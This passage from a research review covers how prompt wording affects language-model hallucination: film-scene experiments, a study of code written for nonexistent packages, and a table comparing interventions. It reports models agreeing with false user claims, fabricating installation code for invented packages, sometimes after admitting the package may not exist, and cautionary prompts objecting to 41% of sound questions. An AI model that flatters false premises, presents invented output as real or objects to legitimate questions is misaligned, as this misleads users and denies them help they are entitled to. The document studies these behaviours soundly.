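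By the same estimate, 11.6% of the films contain a reference, but Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers describe as strongly resilient, confirmed one in only 7.1%. It must therefore have failed to confirm at least 39% of the real references, even after the follow-up. The exact figure is uncertain because a language model judged the answers and made some mistakes, but Claude's low rate doesn't mean that it could tell real scenes from invented ones.

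The effect of the follow-up is clear, but the effect of the first question is harder to judge because the comparison doesn't include a neutral version, such as "Does this film mention Hitler?"

In a second experiment, HAUNT, Dutta and colleagues had five models write true and false statements about each film, then judge whether each was true. In a new conversation, a user described the false scenes as personal favourites. DeepSeek went along with 64.6% of them and Gemini with 58.7%, against 13.3% for GPT-5, 11.2% for Grok 4 and very few for Claude. Yet when asked directly, DeepSeek and Gemini had correctly judged 92% and 94% of their own statements, excluding those they answered with "I don't know". As with the absent magazine, it might help to ask first whether the scene exists. The user never named a real scene as a favourite, so the experiment doesn't show how often the more resistant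 models would have disputed real ones.

GPT-5 resisted the false favourite scenes much better than the question about Hitler, possibly because a detailed false scene often contradicts the plot, as when an escaped prisoner is recaptured, while a passing reference to Hitler contradicts nothing. An invented hot spring may be more like the reference to Hitler, because a model could have learned a fair amount about Weldborough without learning anything that rules out a spring there.

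### Routine work or an open question

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 openly available models on 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil, some for impossible algorithms and others naming software packages that do not exist. A package is a bundle of reusable code that a programmer downloads by name, so an invented package is a kind of hallucinated destination. It is also a security risk, because an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name for people to download.

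The models wrote code with no real basis for 54% of the requests and refused 31%. For invented packages from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, they wrote such code 94% of the time. When asked to use the nonexistent "dotenv-vault-lite", for example, DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, several options and a security tip. The rate was 63% for Python packages and 33% for Java, so even within programming, the result for one kind of name doesn't carry over to another. When the request misspelled the name of a real package, the models fabricated an answer only 14% of the time.

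The researchers placed each request in one of ten frames. The table shows the hallucination rate for some of these frames, across all kinds of impossible request.

| Framing | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| A short example for internal documentation | 64% |
| Part of modernising a service | 63% |
| A request from the user's technical lead | 56% |
| A user with a deadline | 52% |
| A quick question | 44% |
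| Someone learning the language | 43% |

The documentation frame and the two lowest frames differed by about 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 34). Requests that sounded like approved, routine work did worse than requests that mentioned a deadline or a boss, so social pressure doesn't seem to be the main explanation.

The evidence is weaker than that interval suggests, because each request appeared in only one frame. The documentation frame had 23 requests and the learner frame had 32 different ones, and the learner requests may have been easier to recognise as impossible. The frames ranked in the same order after the researchers adjusted for the type of request, but repeating every request in all ten frames would be a better test.

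Dasu and colleagues did measure wrongful refusals. They wrote 91 similar requests that the models could fulfill, for example by replacing an invented package in the original request with a real one that does the same job. The models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 answers. No frame can therefore have caused many wrongful refusals, and asking a question instead of assigning a task seems to have almost no downside. That might not hold for very obscure packages, which a cautious model could mistake for invented ones.

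If the effect carries over to travel, "Write a short description of the hot springs in Weldborough for our website" would produce more inventions than "I'm visiting Weldborough. How do I get to the hot springs?" Rephrasing the request would still leave a serious problem, since even the best frames had hallucination rates above 40%. In 19% of the hallucinations, the models said that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway.

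### The wordings compared

The table lists these wordings alongside the main interventions from the earlier sections. The effects can't be ranked by size because the tasks, models and definitions of an error differ. A downside marked "not measured" could be small or large.

| Wording | Object tested | Effect | Cost for real things or answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "NA" offered as an answer | Invented bacteria | Not isolated by the overall rates | Not measured |
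| "I don't know" required when unsure (anecdote) | A sitcom episode that probably exists | Most invented answers became "I don't know" | Abstention on a question that probably had an answer |
| "I don't know" allowed | Physics videos with missing evidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 83% of unanswerable questions, up from 30% | None for Gemini; a small model wrongly declined 26%, up from 3% |
| Stated penalty, ordinary models | Exam questions | Almost no change | Almost none, because models rarely abstained |
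| Stated target, specially trained model | Questions with answers | About 16 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions | About 14 fewer correct answers per 100 |
| Request for truth | Facts the model had given correctly six times | Wrong 4% to 12% of the time; no matched plain prompt | Abstentions not separated from errors |
| Request for a short answer | Questions based on false or satirical content | Resistance to misinformation fell by up to 20% | Not measured |
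| Confident user | False or unproven claims, including cryptids | Rejection of claims fell by up to 15% | Not measured |
| Follow-up that repeats the claim | Film scenes, mostly nonexistent | Agreement rose from 41% to 53% | Not measured directly; Claude Sonnet 4 missed at least 39% of real scenes |
| Routine task instead of a question | Impossible programming requests | Hallucinations at 64% instead of 43% to 44% | One wrongful refusal in 1,547 answers across all frames |
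| Warning about inaccurate information | Made-up medical terms | Acceptance fell from 66% to 44% | Not measured |
| Cautionary prompt optimised by a program | False beliefs about cancer | Best correction rate rose from 43% to 80% | Objections to 41% of sound questions |
| Warning about a wrong location hint | Street photographs | 6 to 8 fewer answers per 100 repeated the hint; accuracy clearly rose only at recognisable sites | Fewer answers named a particular building |
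| Checklist of visible details | Street photographs | No clear change in accuracy | No clear change |
| Feedback naming the invented objects | Robot plans with every needed object missing | Invented objects fell from 68% to 34% | Not measured |
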